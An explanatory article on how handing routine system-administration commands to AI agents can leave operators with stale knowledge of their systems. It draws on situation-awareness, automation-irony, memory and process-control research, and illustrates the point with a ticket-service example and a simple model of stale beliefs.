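# Loss of operator situation awareness when AI agents carry out routine system commands

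## What an operator knows about a system, and what changes when an agent runs the commands

People who run computer systems learn about them partly by working on them. An administrator who checks how full a disk is, edits a setting and restarts a program then knows how full the disk is, what the setting is and when the program last started. If an AI agent does this work instead, the system ends up in the same condition, but the administrator may have only a vague idea of what that condition is. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call an operator's knowledge of a system's condition *situation awareness*. They were studying how automation affects it in pilots and plant controllers decades before language models could run commands.

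Suppose a web service that sells theatre tickets runs on two machines. The live machine answers customers' requests, and the other stands by in case the live one fails. The live machine's 100-gigabyte disk is 94% full, so the operator asks an agent to free some space. The operator also asks it to raise the service's limit on open database connections from 100 to 200 and restart the web process so that the new limit takes effect. The agent deletes 40 gigabytes of old logs (a program's records of its own activity), edits the settings file, restarts the process and reports success. The work takes about a minute, and the service is fine afterwards.

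An *operator* is the person responsible for a running system, such as a controller in a chemical plant or a developer who looks after the servers their code runs on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The agents that matter for situation awareness are those that issue commands and change a real system on an operator's behalf. A *command* is a single instruction to the system. Some commands only read information, such as how full each disk is, while others change something, such as by deleting a file.

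*System state* is what is true of the system at a given moment: which files exist, which processes are running, what the settings are, which credentials (the passwords and keys that let one program use another) still work, and which of the two machines is live. Parts of the state can be inconsistent with each other. Between the agent's edit and the restart, the settings file held the new limit of 200, but the process kept using 100 because it had read the file when it started. An operator who has forgotten the change by Thursday and works from the old limit has a *stale belief*, one that was once true but no longer is.

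Operators have long handed commands to machines, mostly through scripts. A script that clears old logs every night takes the chore away just as an agent does, but the operator can infer more afterwards about what the script did. Microsoft points out in the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, that a script runs the same action regardless of context. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) An operator who has read the script therefore knows what it did last night. The agent may restart a slow service on one occasion and add capacity on another, depending on what it finds, so an operator who knows only that it dealt with the problem does not know how.

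*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that an agent's course of action takes shape while it works, and that a model update or a change in instructions can make the "same" agent behave differently from one occasion to the next. The paper concludes that a person and an agent may share an awareness of the situation even as the person loses real oversight. The argument is theoretical and has no experiment to support it. But its premise holds even for the ticket service, where "free some space" could have meant deleting logs, compressing them or emptying a cache.

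### Situation awareness, and what it is not

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, still starts from her definition. It has three levels. The first is perceiving the facts: the disk is 94% full, the connection limit is 100, the web process has been up since last Tuesday. The second is understanding what the facts mean. For example, the disk might be nearly full of logs because someone switched on detailed logging last week and forgot about it. The third is projecting what will happen next. If the logs grow by 2 gigabytes a day, the 6 gigabytes left on Monday morning will last three days. If an agent then frees 40 gigabytes, the disk will have room for 23 days of logs, but it will fill up again because detailed logging is still on. An operator who reads "freed 40 GB" in the agent's report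 has a correct fact but may not know why the disk filled up or that it will happen again.

Endsley later found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. The count includes only studies that found this link, so it doesn't show how often researchers looked for it and didn't find it. Even so, these studies are good evidence that situation awareness is more than a feeling of knowing what is going on.

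A *mental model* is the operator's understanding of how the system is built and behaves, for example that the service has a web process and a database, that the process reads its settings only at start-up, and that the logs share a disk with everything else. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which the National Academies describe as needing continual updating within this more stable frame. An operator just back from two weeks' holiday still has a good mental model but almost no situation awareness. They also still have their *skill*, which is the ability to do the work, such as finding the large files, writing the delete command correctly and recovering if it goes wrong.

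Trust is the belief that the agent will do the job properly. It affects situation awareness because people's level of trust influences what they pay attention to, as the National Academies note. An operator who trusts the agent completely has little reason to check the settings file.

With agents, operators also have to keep track of who does what. This used to be fairly fixed, so it belonged to the operator's mental model. The National Academies observe that when tasks pass back and forth between person and machine, the division of labour becomes part of the situation and needs active updating. For example, an operator now has to know whether they or the agent restarted a service.

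### Four stages and three arrangements

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The model is meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. At each stage, the machine's share can range from nothing to everything. When gathering information, for instance, an agent might list every file on the disk or only the dozen it selects as relevant, and the shorter list gives it much more influence over what the operator sees. The *degree of automation* of a task depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has at each.

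Three arrangements between operator and agent then differ mainly in the last two stages.

| Stage | In the ticket service | Human execution | Approval | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading disk use, settings and the process list | Operator, agent or both | Usually the agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Finding that logs fill the disk | Operator, agent or both | Usually the agent | Agent |
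| Choosing an action | Settling on deletion of the old logs | Operator, perhaps on the agent's advice | Agent proposes, operator agrees or refuses | Agent |
| Carrying it out | Issuing the delete command | Operator | Agent, once the operator agrees | Agent |

In *human execution*, the agent may advise, but the person issues the command. An earlier version of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent documentation describes such a read-only mode, in which the agent inspects systems, reports on them and suggests what to do. In *approval*, the agent proposes a command and issues it once the person agrees. In Microsoft's example, a service has slowed because it is using too much memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for the operator to press Approve or Deny. In *full delegation*, the agent acts without asking and reports afterwards, if at all.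 In Microsoft's example of this, the operator reads that the agent has restarted the service and that memory use is back to normal.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends approval for production systems (those customers depend on) and critical infrastructure. It also separates whether an agent must ask for approval from what it has permission to access. Operators choose the mode for each trigger and scheduled task, not for the agent as a whole. The same agent may therefore ask before restarting the ticket service after an alarm but clear the logs every Sunday without asking.

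Approval and human execution can be identical until the last step. In both, the agent may have read the logs, found the cause and recommended the deletion, and the operator may have thought about it for equally long. The only difference is whether the operator then issues the command or presses a button to approve it. Process-control experiments suggest that who carries out the action affects how well people cope when they have to take over. Approval is also prone to *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission requests, nearly all of them harmless.

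Operators can also lack knowledge of a system when they run the commands themselves. An operator who pastes in a delete command on the agent's advice, without having looked at the disk, has carried out the action but relied on the agent for the information behind it.

### Agents on real systems in late 2026

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses to customers were stalling halfway. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis, the alternative explanations it had ruled out, and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read the post and replied with one sentence. 96.9% of all the agent's tool calls (individual operations) only read information.

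Of the four stages, that engineer kept the choice of action and gave up nearly all the gathering and analysis. The engineer therefore ran almost none of the queries through which people ordinarily find out what state a service is in, although leaving those to the agent looks cautious, since reading breaks nothing. Somarouthu fairly answers that a human investigation would not even have started at that hour. With the finished diagnosis, the engineer probably knew more at 2:47 than an engineer without an agent would have known, but may not have known as much as someone who had done the investigation.

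Vendors are offering to give agents more of the operator's work. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on a product that NeuBird AI launched at a trade conference in early December. It makes an agent the incident commander, the person who directs the response to a failure, and brings people in when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president says that it can build a security patch and help roll it out in seconds, subject to the customer's own approvals, a job that used to take one large company a week. That is a sales claim, but it shows what vendors think customers want. Agents are also gaining access to more systems. Microsoft's November post *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud* announces a preview of connectors to its two main rivals' clouds. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more reserved in the conference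 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Palcuie rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from coincidences, and worries about how to use it without eroding human expertise.

The best figures for ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions devoted mainly to operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run. An AI model classified the sessions and judged who made the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. The pattern is still the same as in the ticket service. The operator might decide that the disk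 needs space, for example, and leave the agent to choose which files to delete.

People also become more likely to let an agent act without approval as they get used to it. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Anthropic found that newer users turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent, but in a different way.

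### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Mostly that means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. A *takeover* is the moment when a person steps in and must do by hand what the machine had been doing. It tends to come when something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than usual because the machine has been doing the routine work. Knowledge fades too, since how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training.

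Bainbridge describes situation awareness without using the term. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides the readings, they took in the results of their own predictions and decisions about the plant, which they kept in mind for later use. An operator who has to take over quickly from a machine has had no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

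*Ironies of Automation* is a short essay that draws on other people's studies, and only part of it applies to computer systems. Much of the lost skill Bainbridge had in mind was touch and timing, and restarting a web process doesn't require good timing. The points about memory and the current state still apply, because they depend only on the operator having been out of the work. But Bainbridge also cites a study in which pilots reported planning more under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think. An agent that handles the routine part of an incident might do the same for an operator.

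It would help less with things the operator never knew. Suppose the ticket service's live machine fails on Thursday while the agent is unavailable, and the operator has to move customers to the standby by hand. The agent edited the settings file only on the live machine, so the standby still has a limit of 100 connections. Nothing in Monday's report would have led the operator to think about that limit.

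## How running commands keeps an operator's knowledge current, and how it goes out of date

Suppose the operator of the ticket service does Monday's work by hand, which takes about fifteen minutes instead of one. The operator first has to decide which of the two machines, A or B, to log in to. Machine A is live, so its disk is the one filling up.

The command `df` then lists how full each disk is. The operator wanted only the figure for the main disk, which is 94% full, but the list also shows that the separate backup disk is 71% full. Nobody needs the backup figure on Monday. By Thursday the operator will probably have forgotten it, but may still remember that the backups had room to spare.

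To find out what is taking up the space, the operator has to guess where to look. They try the log directory, which holds more than 50 gigabytes, with one file for each day. The files are about 0.3 gigabytes each through last Monday and about 2 gigabytes from Tuesday on. The operator was looking for large files and also learned that something changed on Tuesday.

The delete command prints nothing when it works, so the operator learns nothing from its output. But they have to choose a cut-off date, which means asking whether anyone still needs the old logs, for instance to settle a dispute with a customer. If they delete everything from before last Tuesday, on Thursday they will probably remember roughly how far back the logs go, because they chose the date.

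The operator opens machine A's copy of the settings file to raise the connection limit. A few lines from the limit, they see that logging is set to its most detailed level, and the file's date shows that someone last edited it on Tuesday. They now know why the disk filled up and can ask colleagues who turned detailed logging on. The operator then changes the limit from 100 to 200. Because they had to pick a machine, they may also think of machine B's copy.

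Restarting the web process cuts off customers halfway through a purchase, so the operator waits for a quiet moment. After the restart, the operator runs a status command to confirm that the process is running. The command also prints the last few lines of the log, including a warning that the password for the payment company's system expires in twelve days.

The agent could run exactly the same commands and get exactly the same output. Its report might then read: "Freed 40 GB, raised the connection limit to 200 and restarted the web process." All of that is true, but an operator who reads only the report does not learn:

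- that detailed logging is on, so the disk will fill up again
- that the logs from before last Tuesday are gone
- that machine B still has the old limit
- when the web process restarted, and so whether the restart explains a customer's complaint
- that the payment password is about to expire
- how full the backup disk is.

A longer report could include all six. An operator could also ask the agent about any of them, but would have to think of the question first, and nothing in the short report suggests asking about the payment password.

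### Memory for what people produce and do

Running the commands shows the operator more information and may also make the same information easier to remember. Psychologists have tested this possible memory benefit for decades, though none of the experiments described here involved system administration.

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves than when they read it. Some cards gave students a word, the first letter of a second word, and a rule connecting the two. For example, given "rapid", the letter "f" and the rule "synonym", nearly everyone comes up with "fast". Other cards showed both words, and the students only had to read them. The students said both words aloud either way, and the rules left so little choice that they nearly always produced the same words that were on the reading cards.

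In all five experiments, which had 12 to 24 participants each, students remembered words they had produced better than words they had read. It made no difference whether they knew a test was coming. The gap was not always large. In the last experiment, which used rhyming pairs, students shown the first word of a pair recalled the second 68% of the time if they had produced it and 61% if they had read it.

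When Slamecka and Graf tested recognition of rhyming pairs, the benefit applied only to the word the student had produced, not to the word printed next to it. The results for recall were less clear. If the same is true of commands, choosing a cut-off date helps the operator remember the date but not the 71% on the backup disk. The students could usually tell which words they had produced and which they had only read, but they were wrong about a quarter of the time, within minutes. An operator who shares work with an agent could likewise misremember which of them restarted a process.

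How much better people recall words they produce than words they read depends on how the experiment is designed. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found signs that the effect is exaggerated when the same people produce some words and read others, partly because the two kinds of word compete for attention. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) count it among several well-known findings about recall that are less stable than they seem. It often shrinks or disappears when one group produces every word and another reads every word.

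Experiments on memory for actions come closer to running commands. Typically, people get a list of phrases such as "comb your hair", act out each phrase, read it or watch the experimenter do it, and then recall as many as they can. *The Enactment Effect* (Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes, 2022) combined 145 such studies and measured differences in standard deviations, a scale on which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Acting out the phrases improved recall by 1.23 compared with reading them, or by 0.84 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Compared with watching, the improvement was only 0.51, before any such correction. Results varied so much between studies that a new comparison of acting with watching could easily find no difference, or even the reverse.

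Steffens, von Stülpnagel and Schult (2015), in *Memory Recall After "Learning by Doing" and "Learning by Viewing"*, doubt that doing has any general advantage over watching. They agree that people who have performed an action are better at recognising it later, but the advantage mostly disappeared when people had to recall actions without a prompt, which is harder. They reviewed about three dozen experiments in which each person either did everything on a list or watched everything, and doing came out ahead in only seven. In 14 of the experiments, the actions formed a sequence with a purpose, such as folding a paper frog. Doing did not come out ahead overall in any of those 14, and in two of them the watchers recalled more. Freeing up a disk is closer to a purposeful sequence than to a list of unrelated actions, so this is strong evidence against the idea that operators must run commands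 themselves to remember them.

The finding that watching can match doing is only limited evidence that delegation does no harm. Steffens and colleagues point out that the watcher has to see everything. For example, a person teaching someone a computer program has to show every mouse click and keyboard shortcut. An agent's one-line report shows far less. They also found that when people performed some steps and watched others, they tended to forget the ones they had watched. Operators who run some commands and leave the rest to an agent are in much the same position.

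Human-factors researchers often describe the difference as one between active and passive processing. People who have to act on information look for it and compare it with what they expected, while people who only monitor can see it without thinking about it. Endsley and Kiris, for example, blamed passive processing for the loss of situation awareness they found in a 1995 experiment on automation. The word experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Slamecka and Graf considered whether producing a word makes people think more deeply about it. They objected that people would then have to think just as deeply about the word printed next to it, yet the students did not recognise that word any better.

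These experiments suggest that people remember what they do somewhat better than what they watch, and sometimes no better. Memory would then be the smaller part of the problem on Monday. An operator who reads the agent's report never sees the warning, so forgetting can't explain why they don't know about the payment password on Thursday.

### Typing or pasting a suggested command

Operators often type commands that an agent has worked out and suggested. Roberts and colleagues conclude that planning an action contributes more to memory than the movement does. They cite an experiment by Zimmer and Engelkamp in which people who copied the experimenter's action remembered it no better than people who only watched. People who worked out the action from a phrase remembered it better than both groups.

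An operator who types a command suggested by an agent is copying it. If the agent suggests `find /var/log/tickets -mtime +5 -delete`, it has already chosen the directory and the age in days, set by the 5, after which files are deleted. The operator still has to read the command slowly enough to type it, and might stop at the 5 and wonder whether five days is long enough to keep the files. That chance to catch a mistake probably matters more than any effect on memory.

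An operator who pastes a command does not even have to read it slowly. The keystrokes are the same whatever the command does, and Roberts and colleagues report that movements unrelated to a phrase do not help people remember it. But the operator still has to open a window on a particular machine, so they need to know which machine they want. They also get the same full output as someone who types, so pasting `df` still puts the backup disk's 71% on the screen. The window also keeps earlier commands and their output. The system administrators studied for *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) used this history to remind themselves where they were.

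Operators can be wrong about the state of a system even when they run the commands themselves and have the full output in front of them. Barrett and colleagues, who filmed nearly 200 hours of administrators' work, describe a database administrator, Christine, doing a job for the first time. She used scripts and notes that her colleague Mike had made the last time he did it, and he sat next to her and checked each command she typed. In the final rehearsal, a script failed partway through because someone had accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing it. Christine and Mike both thought the script had created a faulty table, and they spent a long time trying to delete a table that did not exist. Getting the system back to its starting point took more than an hour.

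### Habit, scripts and stale beliefs before AI

The case for running commands by hand is also weaker for commands people run out of habit. An operator who has typed `df` every morning for a year has little to decide and may not take in the output. Even if they do, they can easily confuse Monday's figure with last Friday's. The memory experiments are of limited help here because the words people had to learn did not change from day to day. When Slamecka and Graf gave students the same list five times, the advantage of the produced words narrowed in the last two rounds but did not disappear.

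Doing the work can also make people overconfident. Steffens and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had performed the actions expected the memory test to be easy and were surprised at how badly they did. This is a reason to be cautious about what administrators say they know. In *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness*, Hrebec and Stiber (2001) asked 54 administrators where their knowledge of their systems came from. On average, they credited 49% to hands-on experience, 25% to their own reading and research, and only 13% to training courses and formal education. Those who gave more credit to hands-on experience tended to think they knew their systems better, with a modest correlation of 0.35.

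The respondents were volunteers from internet newsgroups who rated themselves, and Hrebec and Stiber concede that the correlation might be "self-congratulatory". The survey also asked about people's mental models rather than their knowledge of the current state. Hrebec and Stiber base their argument about situation awareness on an analogy. When the car in front skids, they write, the driver is likely to respond better than a passenger who suddenly gets the wheel, even if the passenger has been watching the road.

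Long before AI agents arrived, many administrators had scripts do some of their monitoring instead of checking each system by hand. In the 2004 field study, Barrett and colleagues met a database administrator whose scripts collected data from many databases, turned it into web pages and raised an alarm under certain conditions. Administrators like this one still decided for themselves what the scripts should check and what was worth an alarm. Delegation to an agent should be compared with this way of working rather than with typing every command by hand.

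Operators had outdated beliefs about their systems before AI too. Barrett and colleagues retell the story of an operator who reformatted a backup disk, assuming that there was a second backup. The second backup had failed long before, and nobody had repaired it. The operator had not learned of the failure or checked the disk since. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and the organisation lost a significant amount of data.

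### A model of stale beliefs

A small model shows how missed changes and infrequent checks combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

In a simple model, one item of system state, such as the connection limit, changes at random moments, on average *c* times a month. The operator learns of each change with probability *p*, perhaps by making it or reading about it. The operator also inspects the item at random moments, on average *r* times a month, and an inspection always corrects an outdated belief.

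Whether the operator's belief is right at a given moment depends only on the last thing that happened to the item. If that was an inspection or a change that the operator registered, the belief is right. If it was a change that the operator missed, the belief is stale. Changes and inspections together happen *c* + *r* times a month, so the probability that the last one was a change is *c*/(*c* + *r*). The probability that the operator missed it is 1 − *p*. Multiplying the two gives the long-run share of stale beliefs:

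*c*(1 − *p*) / (*c* + *r*)

Suppose the ticket service has 40 such items, each of which changes once a month. An operator who runs the commands registers 90% of the changes and sees each item four times a month, often while doing something else. The share of stale beliefs is 0.1/5, or 2%, about 1 item. An operator who delegates the work registers 30% of the changes and sees each item once every two months. The share of stale beliefs is 0.7/1.5, or 47%, about 19 items.

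| Stale beliefs among 40 items | Sees each item 4 times a month | Sees each item once in 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Registers 90% of changes | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Registers 30% of changes | 5.6 | 18.7 |

Missing more changes multiplies the number of stale beliefs by 7, and looking less often multiplies it by a little over 3. An operator who delegates is likely to do both, because running commands to make changes is also how people come across everything else. A belief stays stale until the operator either inspects the item, at rate *r*, or registers its next change, at rate *cp*. With these numbers, a stale belief lasts about six days on average for the operator who runs the commands and more than five weeks for the one who delegates.

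The table also suggests that delegation need not leave the operator with so many stale beliefs. An operator who delegates but takes in 90% of changes by reading a good record of them would have about 3 stale beliefs, even without inspecting anything more often. But agents make changes easier, so there may be more of them. If each item changed twice a month, the operator who delegates would have about 22 stale beliefs instead of 19.

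The model counts every item equally, although being wrong about which machine is live matters far more than being wrong about the size of a log. It leaves out forgetting, so an operator who once noticed the new limit of 200 is treated as knowing it until it changes again. It treats the items separately, although a single `df` checks several disks at once. It also assumes that people check items at random. In practice they check what they are worried about, and a stale belief gives them no reason to worry.

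Two other simplifications matter for takeovers. The formula averages over all moments, but systems often fail soon after a change, which is when the operator's beliefs are most likely to be stale. The model also doesn't distinguish between an operator who is confidently wrong and one who knows they are out of date and will probably check the settings file first.

### Keeping track of the agent as well

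All 40 items in the model belong to the ticket service. An operator who uses an agent also has to keep track of the agent. Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem with autopilots.

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. People make a mode error when they do something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Administrators working without agents sometimes made a similar mistake when they had several windows open on different machines and typed a command into the wrong window. One group joked to Barrett and colleagues that they had a standing award for whoever had done it last.

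A window at least stays connected to the same machine until the administrator changes it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied flight management systems, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route. These systems can change modes without any immediate instruction from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe state. The pilot therefore needs *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

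Losing situation awareness can be fatal. Sarter and Woods describe the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. In that phase of flight, the selection also switched the aircraft into a mode that let it descend with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

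Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events designed to test how well they kept track of the automation's modes. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines' thrust, so they did not switch it off. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the active settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. The researchers deliberately chose unusual, difficult situations, so these rates do not show how often pilots lose track of modes on an ordinary flight.

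The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding what the machine does in that mode, and predicting what comes next. These three difficulties correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied here to awareness of the automation.

All three can arise with an agent's settings. With Microsoft's task-by-task settings, for instance, an operator may forget that a colleague let the agent respond to one kind of alarm on its own, and so believe that it always asks before acting. Or they may know about that exception but not know which commands it covers, or not foresee that their own maintenance work will set off the alarm.

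The operator's knowledge of the agent's permissions can go out of date in the same way. Someone may give the agent a password for a one-off job on machine B and never revoke it. The operator then wrongly believes that the agent cannot reach machine B. Knowing the permissions in general is not enough either, as shown by the pilots who could describe the settings only afterwards.

Unfinished work is harder to keep track of because the system may not have changed yet. The agent might have postponed a restart until 3 a.m., or lost its connection after deleting half of the files on a list, or it might be waiting for an answer. Some of the pilots in the simulator entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. An operator who tells an agent to raise the connection limit can make the same mistake if the agent has only proposed the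 change and is waiting for approval.

Suppose the live machine fails on Thursday, and this time the agent is available. The operator moves customers to machine B and stops the web process on machine A to find out what went wrong. They have checked both machines and know what state each is in. But months ago someone gave the agent a standing instruction to restart machine A's web process whenever it stops. A minute after the operator stops the process, the agent restarts it, and customers whose browsers still connect to machine A can buy seats that machine B has already sold.

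## Process-control experiments on who carries out the action

Operators' knowledge of a system matters most when they have to take over from a machine. Human-factors researchers study takeovers by having people run a simulated plant or vehicle with a machine's help and then making the machine fail. They vary how much of the work the machine does and compare how well people perform before and after the failure.

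The machines in these experiments were not language models, and most of the participants were students with a few hours' training. But an experimenter can give several groups the same faults and advice and change only who carries out the action, which hardly ever happens in a real control room.

### Handing over decisions and handing over actions

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people kept over decisions in a navigation task. An expert system, a program that recommends decisions based on specialists' knowledge, handled some of the decision-making. When it failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide for themselves. They also had low situation awareness, which Endsley and Kiris blamed on passive processing of information. This doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slowdown, since people who haven't made a navigation decision for a while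 may also be slow for lack of practice.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the greatest loss after the failure in this experiment was in a group whose expert system acted with the person's consent.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into four roles: monitoring the display, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. They compared ten ways of sharing these roles between a person and a computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the task, boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The thirty students earned points for eliminating boxes before they reached the centre and lost points for those that reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students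 needed a strategy.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), an earlier account of the experiment, describes four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer stopped helping three times, for a minute each, and the students had to do everything by hand. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the students answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

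While the computer was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also suggested strategies. But the fewest boxes reached the centre when the computer did some or all of the planning, and the most when students worked entirely by hand.

Having the computer carry out the actions became a disadvantage when the computer failed. Students recovered faster if they had helped carry out the actions, for instance by selecting boxes one at a time, than if boxes had been queued in advance for the computer to process. They also dealt with fewer boxes after the failure if they had been using queues. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students thinking about future boxes instead of what was happening at the time. Endsley's lecture slides, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describe these students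 as the people furthest out of the loop. An operator who approves a plan of ten commands and then turns to other work is in a similar position if the agent stops at the sixth.

The results for situation awareness were the opposite. The students' answers differed only on questions about what the situation meant, such as which boxes were most urgent. They answered these better when the computer chose the option or shared in the choice, even under full automation. Students who did everything by hand understood the situation less well, probably because they were busier.

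In one of the ten arrangements, the computer chose the option and carried it out, and operators understood the situation well but recovered slowly. Situation awareness therefore did not guarantee a good takeover. An operator could answer every question about the state of the ticket service and still be slow to act when the agent failed.

The experiment could not show how much someone running a computer system misses by not running the commands, because every box was visible on the screen and a student who only watched could see as much as one who worked by hand. It also had no condition in which the computer gave advice and the person alone carried it out, so it could not compare that arrangement with one in which the person approves an action and the computer carries it out.

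### Approving a repair or carrying it out by hand

Manzey and colleagues made that comparison. In their study, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor, set off an alarm. The student then had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which someone or something had to keep the affected part of the system steady.

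The simulation hid important readings, such as tank levels and flow rates, until the student clicked on them, and then showed them for only ten seconds. Because students had to look up the readings, the task was more like running a computer system than the game with the boxes was. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. These tasks stood in for operators' other work.

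The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14:

- The manual group had no help.
- The diagnosis group had a program that named the fault, and the students worked out what to do and did it.
- The advice group had a program that named the fault and listed the necessary actions, which the students carried out by hand.
- The approval group saw the same diagnosis and the same list, and the program carried out all the actions once the student confirmed.

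Participants in the advice group carried out the actions themselves. They had the same information as the approval group, so a difference between the two groups should come from who carried out the actions.

All the students trained for one long session and passed a test on the possible faults. On a later day, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their program's help in the middle three. In the fourth block, the researchers added a seventh fault, which the program misdiagnosed. They had told the students that the program was reliable but not perfect, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

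| | Diagnosis group | Advice group | Approval group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen by hand, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

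The approval group did best while the program was right. All three aided groups diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the manual group. The approval group kept the oxygen in range better than the diagnosis group, and probably better than the advice group. Its members reported the largest drop in workload. They also improved at recording carbon dioxide as soon as they had the program's help, while the other two aided groups improved more slowly.

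The approval group ordered repairs about eight seconds sooner, which is surprising because all three programs gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students who only had to confirm a repair accepted the diagnosis more quickly. Some of the eight seconds may be the time it takes to pick a repair from a menu, which the approval group did not have to do. But menu time can't explain why this group also checked less on the hardest faults.

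On average, students in the aided groups looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. For the hardest faults, readings were not enough, because two faults could produce the same ones. The student had to operate a control and see how the system responded. Students in the approval group usually looked at the readings but tended to skip this test. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a habit had carried over, since this group never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair. If the same happens with agents, an operator who mostly approves commands might still read the ticket service's logs but be less likely to run a test, such as stopping one process to see whether the errors stop too.

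In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, the three aided groups identified faults about equally well, and faster than in the first block. Relying on the program's diagnoses for two hours had not noticeably harmed their ability to make their own. However, the diagnosis and advice groups had become considerably better at keeping the oxygen in range since the first block, as people do with practice, while the approval group had become slightly worse.

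Manzey and colleagues call this effect weak. When they combined the diagnosis and advice groups and compared them with the approval group, the difference was barely statistically significant. They had also lost four students' oxygen data to technical problems. But they point out that in real jobs such effects build up over months or years, so an experiment lasting a few hours may underestimate them.

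The approval group had not improved at one specific skill, keeping the oxygen steady, which the program had been doing for them. This looks more like a lack of practice than a loss of situation awareness, which the researchers did not measure in this experiment. The result is good evidence that people need to carry out a task to get better at it, but much weaker evidence about whether carrying out commands keeps an operator informed about the state of the system.

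The students also did not need to work out the actions themselves to improve. The advice group followed the program's list and improved about as much as the diagnosis group, whose members had to remember what to do. For this kind of skill, following good instructions by hand seems to have been enough practice. An operator may likewise get better at moving customers to the standby machine by carrying out an agent's instructions, even if the agent wrote every step.

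### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

The seventh fault in the fourth block tested for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence for oneself. Of the 14 students working without the program, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly. In the aided groups, 18 of 42 students accepted the program's wrong diagnosis.

People often act on bad advice even when they carry out the repair by hand. Half of the advice group, who made the repair themselves, accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with just over a third of the approval group. The difference was only two people, so a larger experiment might find that either arrangement is somewhat safer.

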